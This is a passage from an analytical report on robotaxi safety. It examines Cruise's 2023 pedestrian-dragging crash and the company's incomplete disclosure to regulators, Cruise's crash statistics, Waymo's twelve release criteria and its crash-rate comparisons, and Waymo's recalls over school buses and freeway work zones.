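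The total number of deaths also doesn't show who dies, as in the earlier example of the construction workers. Koopman (2023) makes the same objection with imaginary cars that halve American road deaths but kill only pedestrians. Strigini raises a similar concern that early release transfers risk from future road users to present ones, who may not benefit themselves.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier recounts two opposing comparisons between automated cars and medical trials. A neurosurgeon compares the cars to a treatment that works so well that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. A book on automated driving counters that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. The book's comparison is weak as it stands, because people also die in successful drug trials, and the relevant test is whether more die with the treatment than without it. However, unlike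 patients in a trial, pedestrians have not agreed to take part.

Public reaction also matters for the RAND argument, because the cars can save many lives only if people allow them on the road. Schneier says that people treat deaths caused by computers differently from deaths caused by human drivers, though he expects this to change with experience. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that average safety is too abstract to reassure people, and that individual stories of unsafe robotaxis easily outweigh it. If one such story leads a city to ban the cars, releasing them early could delay the benefits that Kalra and Groves hoped to bring sooner.

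## Cruise: a better average and a withdrawn permit

A million miles of driving is too little to show much about deaths, but it can include enough minor crashes to estimate how often they happen. Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors (GM) controlled, announced in 2023 that its driverless taxis had crashed far less often in their first million miles than human drivers do. That October, one of the taxis dragged an injured woman along the street, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

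### A million miles against human ride-hail drivers

Cruise's cars took fifteen months to drive the million miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco, and had 36 collisions. The usual statistic for American drivers is one reported crash per 515,000 miles. By that standard, the cars crashed about 18 times as often as people. Cruise objected, with good reason, that the statistic omits minor collisions that nobody reports, counts a two-car crash only once, and includes quiet rural roads.

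The company wanted a human crash rate for the same streets. National data could not supply one because they cover only crashes reported to the police, according to UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023). UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transport research institute, worked with GM and a similar institute at Virginia Tech to record 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, excluding some faster roads. Michigan's fleet was larger, but Virginia Tech's had more precise instruments. Some cars belonged to both fleets, which helped the researchers estimate how many crashes each method missed.

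Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives the resulting human rates, and PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* gives the reductions the company claimed. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Type of collision | Human rate per million miles | Claimed reduction | Implied number for Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9 | 65% | 23 |
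| With a meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 74% | 3 |
| With the driver as primary contributor | 32.45 | 94% | 2 |

Cruise evidently counted about 23 of its 36 collisions. It explained that it included only collisions a human driver would also have reported, because its sensors can detect the tap of a hand. This is a fair adjustment, but Cruise decided which collisions qualified. Counting all 36 would reduce the 65% to 45%.

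The injury figure is much less certain because it is based on three collisions in a million miles. If collisions occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction runs from 25% to 95%. The study also classed every human driver's crash with a pedestrian or cyclist as serious. Cruise's cars had five such collisions, plus one with another vehicle that caused a reported injury. Under the same rule, Cruise would have had at least six serious collisions, and the reduction would be at most about half. But in all five collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, the person had touched a stationary car, and the equipment in the human study might have missed such contacts.

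The 94% figure is the weakest of the three. Cruise assumed that human drivers were the primary contributor to half their crashes, then judged its own cars' contribution case by case. It also built the statistical model that combined the two human fleets. The company acknowledged that its record needed many more miles for statistical power.

Even so, the comparison was better than most because it covered the same kind of work in the same city and included crashes that police never hear about. The cars probably crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers.

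### From the first impact to the final stop

After the October crash, Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission but blacked out much of Exponent's technical detail. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) criticized the redactions and described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants.

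At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman started to cross 5th Street against a pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her. The Cruise car then hit her too. Times in the table start from that second impact.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph without braking. The Cruise car, in the next lane, is driving at 17.6 mph. |
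| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right. |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 s | It stops for less than a tenth of a second. |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again and reaches 7.7 mph. |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet. |

Until the Nissan hit the woman, the software had tracked both correctly, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path and didn't account for the possibility that a collision could throw the woman into it.

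Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and then about another second to brake. It added that the car might not have avoided her even if its software had reacted to the first collision. That second claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the car hit her would have been early enough, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point.

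The dragging resulted from a series of decisions after the impact:

1. The software registered a collision and had to estimate how severe it was. It treated anything other than a large object or motor vehicle as a vulnerable person, so its failure to keep identifying the woman as a pedestrian made no difference here.
2. To work out which side of the car had made contact, the software used its latest tracking data. Just before the impact, the lidar could see only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software concluded that she had hit the side of the car.
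3. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the programmed response was to pull over in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge. The software therefore rejected the spot and drove on.
5. A side camera showed her legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not track them. It ordered the final stop because the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a malfunction.

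Pulling over makes sense after a light scrape, because a car stopped in the road can block traffic or cause another crash. Cruise intended the manoeuvre to bring a car to a "minimal risk condition", away from moving traffic. People had already complained that its taxis got stranded and interfered with emergency vehicles, Smart Cities Dive reports.

### A bad location and a bad rule

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The system behaved as designed. In ISO 21448's terms, the tracking error was a performance insufficiency, and the decision to pull over without knowing the woman's location revealed an insufficiency of specification. The wrong map label was a data error.

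Better tracking would have prevented the dragging, because the software made an emergency stop when it correctly located a frontal impact. A correct map would probably have prevented it too. But engineers can expect a tracking system to lose sight of someone lying against the bumper, so the rule for what to do next should not have depended on tracking. The software could have kept the car still after any contact with a possible pedestrian until a person had checked the scene. That rule would have worked despite both errors, though it would also have left more cars blocking the street after trivial contacts.

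The failure therefore involved both perception and specification, but the specification was easier to get right. It is unclear how much of it was also a failure of learning. Exponent says the part that predicted other people's movements was a deep-learning model, but redactions cover most of the explanation of tracking and collision detection.

Cruise responded by recalling 950 driving systems. NHTSA (2023), the federal vehicle regulator, identifies the defect as a collision detection subsystem that may improperly make a car pull over after a crash. Cruise said its software update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. According to a company statement in Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on its driverless cars before they returned to service.

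### Two grounds for suspending the permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October for two reasons. First, the dragging raised concerns that Cruise's other driverless vehicles also could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. Second, Cruise failed to disclose at a meeting on 3 October that the car had moved again after hitting the woman. In the DMV's view, that omission hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe.

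Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. City officials who had a clear view of the video immediately asked about the second movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another agency, and Cruise did not send the department the full video until ten days after the meeting.

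Company leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. They showed journalists a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, and kept showing it after they had the full version. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators.

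The disclosure failure also makes it harder to rely on Cruise's safety statistics. Cruise had decided which collisions counted, how serious they were and who had contributed most, so outsiders can accept the figures only if they trust the company to report its worst crashes fully. Stanford CIS objected to the company's talk of "restoring" trust because the word implies that Cruise had once earned that trust.

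Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The Public Utilities Commission accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days, and Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. It later paid federal penalties over its crash reporting, and GM eventually stopped funding the robotaxi programme.

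### Is a better average enough?

The crash would hardly have changed Cruise's average. By October the company had driven more than five million miles. At the rate of the first million, its cars would have had about 15 collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. One more would raise the rate from 3.0 to 3.2 per million miles and lower the claimed reduction from 74% to 73%.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. They want it to rest on a like-for-like comparison, including the safety equipment of the cars. Otherwise a new car's automatic emergency brake could hide the fact that its computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. They add five conditions:

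- The system must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.
- It must almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human.
- Its makers must follow the industry's safety standards.
- Each dangerous behaviour must meet the regulator's standard of acceptable risk, whatever the overall crash rate.
- Its makers must deal with questions of ethics and equity, such as openness about crashes and who takes the blame.

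The October crash strongly supports Koopman and Widen's condition on negligence, though they did not use it because its facts were still under investigation when they wrote. Exponent thought that a human driver might well have hit the woman, but that an alert one would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and a human who drove on like this could not use a good average safety record as a defence.

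They also want companies to count crashes that were mainly someone else's fault. One of their examples closely matches the only crash with a reported injury in Cruise's first million miles. A robotaxi turned left across the path of a speeding car because its software predicted that the car would turn, as the car's lane required. The car went straight instead, and the robotaxi stopped in front of it. The police held the other driver responsible, but a careful driver in the robotaxi's place would have waited. Cruise changed its software and issued a recall.

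The condition on separate behaviours matches what regulators did. NHTSA's recall concerned one subsystem, and Cruise's overall crash rate did not prevent it. In August 2024 Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles because they might brake unexpectedly when a car or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). Judging behaviours separately makes particular sense for a fleet, since every car with the same software has the same defect.

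It is harder to say whether Cruise met the other conditions. Its percentages do not separate pedestrians from people in cars, and one injured pedestrian in five million miles is too few to show whether risk had shifted between the two groups. The search for unknown hazards that ISO 21448 requires might have exposed the bad rule. Cruise clearly failed on openness. Koopman and Widen warn against using the nearest human as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a machine's failure. The Nissan driver deserved the blame for the first collision, but Cruise's focus on that driver drew attention away from the second.

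The main objection to these conditions is that they could delay a system that saves lives. Cruise cited the RAND model that supports early release. If the company's figures were right, its cars avoided nearly nine collisions with a meaningful risk of injury per million miles, or more than 40 over five million, and taking the cars off the road gives up that benefit.

The strength of this objection depends on what the regulator requires before the cars return. Cruise had a remedy for the collision rule within about five weeks, so requiring that repair first would have caused only a short delay. Cruise's lack of openness did more to prolong the suspension, because the DMV also wanted to know why the company had not shared the full video. Koopman and Widen add that the benefit is uncertain at this stage, because by their count robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each,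 far too few to measure a death rate. Until that rate is known, a regulator has to rely on evidence such as compliance with standards and the absence of negligent driving.

The objection applies more strongly to the ban on shifting risk. Among enough groups of road users or enough cities, a few will appear worse off by chance, even if the system is safer for all of them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below the human rate overall but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. A regulator who insisted that no group or city do worse would have to decide how much evidence of harm to require before stopping the cars.

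## Waymo's release criteria and its record on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven about fifty times as far without a human driver as Cruise had when California suspended its permits. Waymo has published the criteria it uses to approve a release, but not the thresholds for meeting them. It has also published enough crash data for outsiders to redo its calculations, and according to those data, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But in 2025 and 2026 its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway work zones, problems that had not shown up in its crash rates.

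### Twelve criteria without published numbers

Waymo first described its method in 2020, shortly before it opened a driverless service in Phoenix. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) started from the absence of unreasonable risk, the principle behind ISO's standards. It also committed the company to checking on the road whether its cars met the metrics it had used to approve them. A 2023 company paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, divided the work into three phases. Engineers build safety into the system during development, predict how safe a particular release will be, and then gain or lose confidence in that prediction as the cars drive.

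The second phase ends in a decision, which Waymo bases on the twelve criteria listed in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025).

| What they cover | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering and security | 1. System safety; 2. Cybersecurity; 3. Verification and validation |
| Driving | 4. Collision avoidance testing; 5. Predicted collision risk; 6. Impeded progress; 7. Compliance with the rules of the road; 8. Interactions with vulnerable road users; 9. High-severity assessment |
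| Known and newly discovered problems | 10. Conservative severity estimates; 11. Risk management; 12. Field safety |

Some of these are process criteria, which depend on whether staff completed specified work and how rigorously they did it. System safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety all include process criteria. Most of the driving criteria concern performance.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps of this testing. Engineers list specific conflicts a car could meet in the operational design domain and run the candidate release through each one in simulation. They record collisions and the risk of serious injury, combine the results, and compare them with the acceptance criteria. They also report how the domain differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new.

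The high-severity assessment focuses on situations that could badly hurt someone. Waymo checks how many of the foreseeable situations its tests cover and predicts how the release would perform in them. It also tracks how often engineers discover new ones, to gauge how many remain unknown. If engineers used to find fifty new types of dangerous situation in a month of driving and now find two, their list of known types is probably more complete, at least for the roads where the cars drive.

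For the tenth criterion, staff rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, so a near miss with a bicycle would count as the injury that might have happened. Under the eleventh, they look for gaps between how the car should behave and how they expect it to behave, and rate each gap by likelihood and severity. Any risk that stays above "very low" after attempts to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue", which has a deadline and needs review and approval. The twelfth criterion covers monitoring after release, including the option of suspending the service.

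Waymo sets targets for each criterion before every round of evaluation, but Favaro and colleagues publish none of these thresholds. For the high-severity assessment, they write that the company prioritizes groups of situations by a frequency of ">X%", without giving X, much as ISO left X blank in its example of an acceptable accident rate. A few criteria have a clear finishing point even without a number. The tenth, for instance, is complete when staff have dealt with every bug in scope. But for predicted collision risk, a reader would need the number to know how demanding the criterion is.

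The process also relies on judgement. The people involved in the assessment use their expertise to set the targets, and the paper calls the final weighing of all twelve criteria "qualitative". No criterion formally outranks another, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome. But Favaro and colleagues report that single events have blocked or restricted deployments, though they don't identify the events.

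### Who approves a release

Waymo evaluates and approves each release internally. Each method has a specialist owner who runs it, suggests targets and writes a report on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it. A separate internal team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks that team's work for bias.

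The board also decides how widely to use a release. It can leave out a condition such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. A cap limits the damage from a wrong prediction, which is also why Bishop and colleagues proposed staged release. Waymo estimates that the average human driver is involved in 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. If a release is only that safe, the chance of at least one such crash is 19% with a cap of one million miles and 88% with a cap of ten million.

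For each release decision, Waymo combines tests of the new software with road data from older versions that remain "behaviorally relevant". Deciding how much the older data should count is the problem of partial credit that Zhao and colleagues tried to solve with explicit probabilities. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that different sources of data give different degrees of confidence, but they provide no formula for combining them.

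New criteria usually enter this process for information only and become binding later if they prove useful. That makes sense for untried methods, but it means an outsider who knows the list still doesn't know how much each criterion counted in a particular decision. Favaro and colleagues also warn other companies that the twelve criteria are not sufficient by themselves.

### An attentive driver as the reference

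For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The modeled driver is sober and always watching the developing danger, but takes a human response time to start braking or steering.

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) when a child runs out 18 metres ahead, and any driver who reacts will brake at 7 m/s². These numbers are invented to illustrate what the comparison measures.

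| Driver | Response time | Distance before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a phone | 1.5 s | 18 m | hits the child at 43 km/h |
| Attentive person | 0.9 s | 10.8 m | hits the child at about 24 km/h |
| Software | 0.5 s | 6 m | stops 1.7 m short |

A car could hit the child at 30 km/h and still do better than many real drivers, but it would do worse than the attentive one. NIEON is therefore a harder test than the human average, which includes drivers who are drunk, tired or on the phone.

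Waymo's model of a driver who never looks away avoided 62.5% of imminent crashes in simulation, according to TechYes. A regulator who required a car to avoid every crash in such a set would be asking for something attentive people cannot do.

Waymo also compared its car with a human driver after a real collision. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the company's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. At 6 mph, a car has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph. Waymo argued that an attentive human would have hit the child significantly harder.

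That may well be true, but the model only covers what happens once the conflict begins. A careful driver might already have slowed down on a street with a school and a double-parked car. One of Mobileye's five rules is to be careful where the view is blocked, and a model of response time and evasive action doesn't test for that caution.

NIEON can't replace the human average in road statistics either. To calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, researchers would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road, and nobody records this.

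### 271 million miles without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same places. It counts every crash of a given severity involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human estimate, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
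|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution and that the human rate is exact, so they account for chance variation in the number of crashes but not for error in the human rate. Even the low end of each interval is a large reduction. Waymo's serious-injury figure and Cruise's figure for collisions with a meaningful risk of injury both rest on three events. Waymo's is much better supported because human drivers would have had 58 crashes over its distance, compared with only about 12 over Cruise's.

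The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, though a car has less control over being hit from behind. Injury crashes fell by 93% with pedestrians, 86% with cyclists and 82% with motorcyclists. On these figures, Waymo has not lowered its average by moving risk onto people outside cars, one of the things Koopman and Widen wanted companies to rule out.

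### Where the human rate comes from

Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then makes three choices that considerably affect the result.

One adjustment is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has crashed once in 100. Waymo counts its own cars the second way, so the human rate has to be counted that way too. This raises the 2022 national rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make an automated fleet look worse than it is, which was Cruise's complaint about the usual statistic.

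Another adjustment is to weight the human crash rate by where the robotaxis drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. The city's average is then 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, people driving the same mix would have a rate of 4.8. A fleet with a rate of 2.4 is 14% below the city's average and 50% below the weighted rate. The weighted comparison is fairer, but it requires knowing how crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because the mileage data are annual averages.

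The third choice is to correct for crashes that people don't report to the police. Federal estimates put these at 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the reported human injury-crash rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers over Waymo's distance would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

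The size of the benefit is therefore less certain than its direction. In September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between 1,024 and 183 crashes, assuming one injured person per crash. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the difference falls to about 513. This would still be a large benefit, but an estimate of this kind can't support the words "at least 841".

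The benchmark describes the drivers and cars now on the road, so it is suitable for asking whether replacing them would reduce injuries. Koopman and Widen asked for a comparison with equally modern cars, which this benchmark doesn't provide. The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on a closer comparison, using insurance claims from the newest human-driven vehicles.

### The insurers' own count

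In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger published *Rise of the machines*, a separate comparison for IIHS, the insurers' research institute. They began with the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, which include many scrapes that no human driver would report. For 2021 to 2024, they removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736 crashes. They then read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

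Of the crashes, 22% were judged reportable. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Waymo had 89 of the reportable crashes, including 64 in about 50 million miles without a human driver. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting driverless rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Accounting only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 60% to 76%.

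The judgements about which crashes people would report are open to dispute, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have to have missed about 139 for Waymo to match that rate. Their standard may even have counted too many Waymo crashes, because people often don't report crashes they should. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes go unreported.

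The 68% is lower than Waymo's headline figures mainly because it includes crashes that damaged only property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%. Waymo's paper on its first 56.7 million miles had reported 79%, and the company told Claims Journal that the new study validated its analysis (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

The studies' results differ more for individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes over its longer record. The differences in crash severity and time period explain some of this gap. Waymo's weighting may explain more of it, because Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the city's busiest areas, where human drivers crash at a higher rate.

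The IIHS study is a useful check on Waymo's methods, but it isn't an independent sample, because its 50 million miles mostly overlap with the 56.7 million in Waymo's paper. The crash descriptions came from the companies, and Waymo supplied its own mileage. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for studies of this kind. IIHS did judge each crash itself and make its own estimate of the human crash rate. It could not do the same for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

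### What the record can show about deaths

RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far. At the national death rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

The most severe category in Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so its three crashes could include anywhere from zero to three fatal ones. If there had been one death, a fleet at the national rate would do that well about 21% of the time. With three deaths, there would be no evidence of an improvement. The count can also rise later, because Waymo takes the severity from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until the report arrives.

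RAND's national rate is also a poor match for these roads, since it includes motorcycles and the higher speeds of freeways and country roads. The reduction in serious injuries is better evidence. Deaths and serious injuries usually come from the same sorts of crash, so a fleet with 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill probably has fewer deaths too. That inference could be wrong, since a rare fault at high speed could kill several people without first adding much to the injury figures. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the record comes only from urban roads that Waymo had already mapped.

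The miles also belong to many releases. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and has since averaged about 3.4 million a week. A release that the whole fleet used for six weeks would cover around 20 million miles. If it were as dangerous as human drivers, it would cause about four crashes with a serious injury or death on average, with only a 1.5% chance of causing none. Waymo could therefore expect to notice a release that bad, but only after people had been hurt. It would take far longer to notice that a release was twice as dangerous as the one before, because doubling Waymo's usual rate would still mean only about 0.4 such crashes in 20 million miles.

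### Driving past stopped school buses

After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association said that people should judge the technology by millions of miles of consistent data and not by "a single viral video". Mileage data is the better basis for estimating how often people get hurt, but in the school-bus case, the videos revealed a fault that had not shown up in that data.

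American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the bus driver turns off the signals. Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped as required but then drove on too early.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo introduces the first driverless release that the later recall covers. |
| September | An Atlanta television station shows a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. |
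| October | NHTSA opens an investigation. |
| 17 November | Waymo completes a software update. |
| 20 November | The Austin school district has recorded about 1.5 violations a week since the school year began. |
| 1 December | The district releases videos after the 20th violation. |
| 5 December | Waymo announces a recall, which covers more than 3,000 vehicles. |
| January 2026 | Waymo cars illegally pass a stopped bus again, and the NTSB later investigates. |

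The district's lawyer listed 19 violations in a letter. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. At least five happened after Waymo told the district it had fixed the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

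Waymo reported no injuries. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. The violations continued, and later in 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after the company had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

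Unsurprisingly, the crash rate did not reveal the danger. If one illegal pass in 10,000 ended with a car hitting a child, 25 violations would most likely cause no injuries. The law requires everyone to stop because nobody can tell in advance which passes will injure a child.

### Why an update can fail to enforce a clear rule

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the recall filing on the cause of the original fault. Waymo had designed its cars not to block "priority vehicles", including school buses. The software could classify a car that was waiting correctly as blocking the bus, and the car then drove on to clear the road. Cruise's taxi similarly dragged a woman when its software made it pull over to get out of traffic. Clearing the road is sensible in most situations, but in both cases the engineers had not made standing still take priority when it mattered.

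A programmer could write the missing rule in one line, telling the car not to move while the red lights are flashing. That settles the conflict between the two goals, but the rule still depends on perception. The software has to recognize the vehicle as a school bus and detect its lights, which a lorry may hide. Flashing lights are also dark for part of each cycle, so a single image may not show whether they are on. If the software wrongly registers that the lights have stopped flashing, the car will drive past the bus while still following the rule as written. The braking rule had the same weakness when the perceived gap was wrong.

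The rule also needs exceptions, and each one adds a decision that the software can get wrong. For example, drivers on the far side of a central barrier usually don't have to stop, and a police officer may wave traffic through.

If engineers instead retrain the software on examples of stopped buses, the car may still move off too early when a bus is at an unfamiliar angle, or at a junction where there is more pressure to clear the road.

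Testing may not reveal the errors that remain after the update. Suppose the update reduces the error rate to one in 2,000 encounters with a stopped bus. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 61% chance of showing no violations, and the engineers could then reasonably believe they had solved the problem. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. A large fleet may encounter that many stopped buses in ordinary service, which is how engineers discover the remaining errors.

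Nobody has yet established which of these explanations, if any, applies to the violations after November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that one purpose of the new inquiry is to identify their causes.

Peña's claim that the cars did better than people could still be true, because human drivers break this law too. But the claim is about how often violations happen, and the law doesn't permit any. A regulator may still decide to tolerate a few violations from a fleet that prevents many injuries, but the regulator should be the one to decide, and would need to know the violation rate to do so.

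### Past the signs and into freeway work zones

Starting in early April 2026, Waymo cars in Arizona and California drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, some with work under way. Waymo's recall listed at least 13 cases, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. In a video accompanying CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a Bay Area couple said their car had sped through a construction zone with police following.

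Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software so they would recognize and avoid freeway construction zones. By August it was planning driverless tests on freeways in Dallas. Most of the closures were planned in advance, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), so better information about closed roads might have prevented some of the incidents even if the cars misread the signs. Nebot and Berrio Perez had listed construction zones among the situations that learned systems handle without specific programming. Waymo's cars probably handle most of them, but a car that misses even one closure sign could reach people working on a freeway.

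Waymo's published comparison would have been a poor guide to this risk in any case, because its human benchmark leaves out freeways.

Waymo handled this problem more cautiously than the one with school buses. It removed freeways from service while it worked on a repair, one of the controls that Favaro and colleagues describe. The Austin school district had requested a similar pause during school hours, but Waymo relied on a software update instead, and the later violations suggest that the request was reasonable. A pause would have added some risk, since some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often. But it would have lasted only until Waymo could show that the repair worked, and it would have covered the hours when children were most exposed.

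### Can outsiders check the criteria?

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* presents the company's release criteria as a "concrete, proven model" for the industry and argues that crash data from the road confirm the predictions Waymo makes before each release. It also claims that no other company in the field had published as much about its process. The crash data are unusually open, since anyone can download the mileage, match each crash to a federal report and recalculate the rates, which was impossible with Cruise's figures.

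Waymo's good record is evidence in its favour, because a company with a careless approval process would be unlikely to cover 271 million miles with so few injuries. But the record doesn't show how much the release criteria contributed. If the engineers produce good software, most releases will be safe even if the approval step never stops a bad one. To judge the approval step, outsiders would need to know which releases Waymo rejected and why.

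They would also need the predictions. Waymo says road data confirm them, but it has not published a predicted crash rate for a release before putting that release on the road. Suppose the company had predicted a 95% reduction in injury crashes and then recorded 82%. The cars would still be much safer than human drivers, but the method would have been too optimistic, and that would matter a great deal when applying it to the next city or to freeways.

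The school-bus fault is the clearest case of Waymo approving a release it should not have, at least in that form. Compliance with the rules of the road is one of the twelve criteria, yet the approved software broke a well-known traffic law about once or twice a week in a single city. The tests may have contained too few school buses, the target may have allowed some violations, or the reviewers may have known about the problem and accepted it. These explanations call for different remedies, but no one outside the company can tell from the published criteria which is right.

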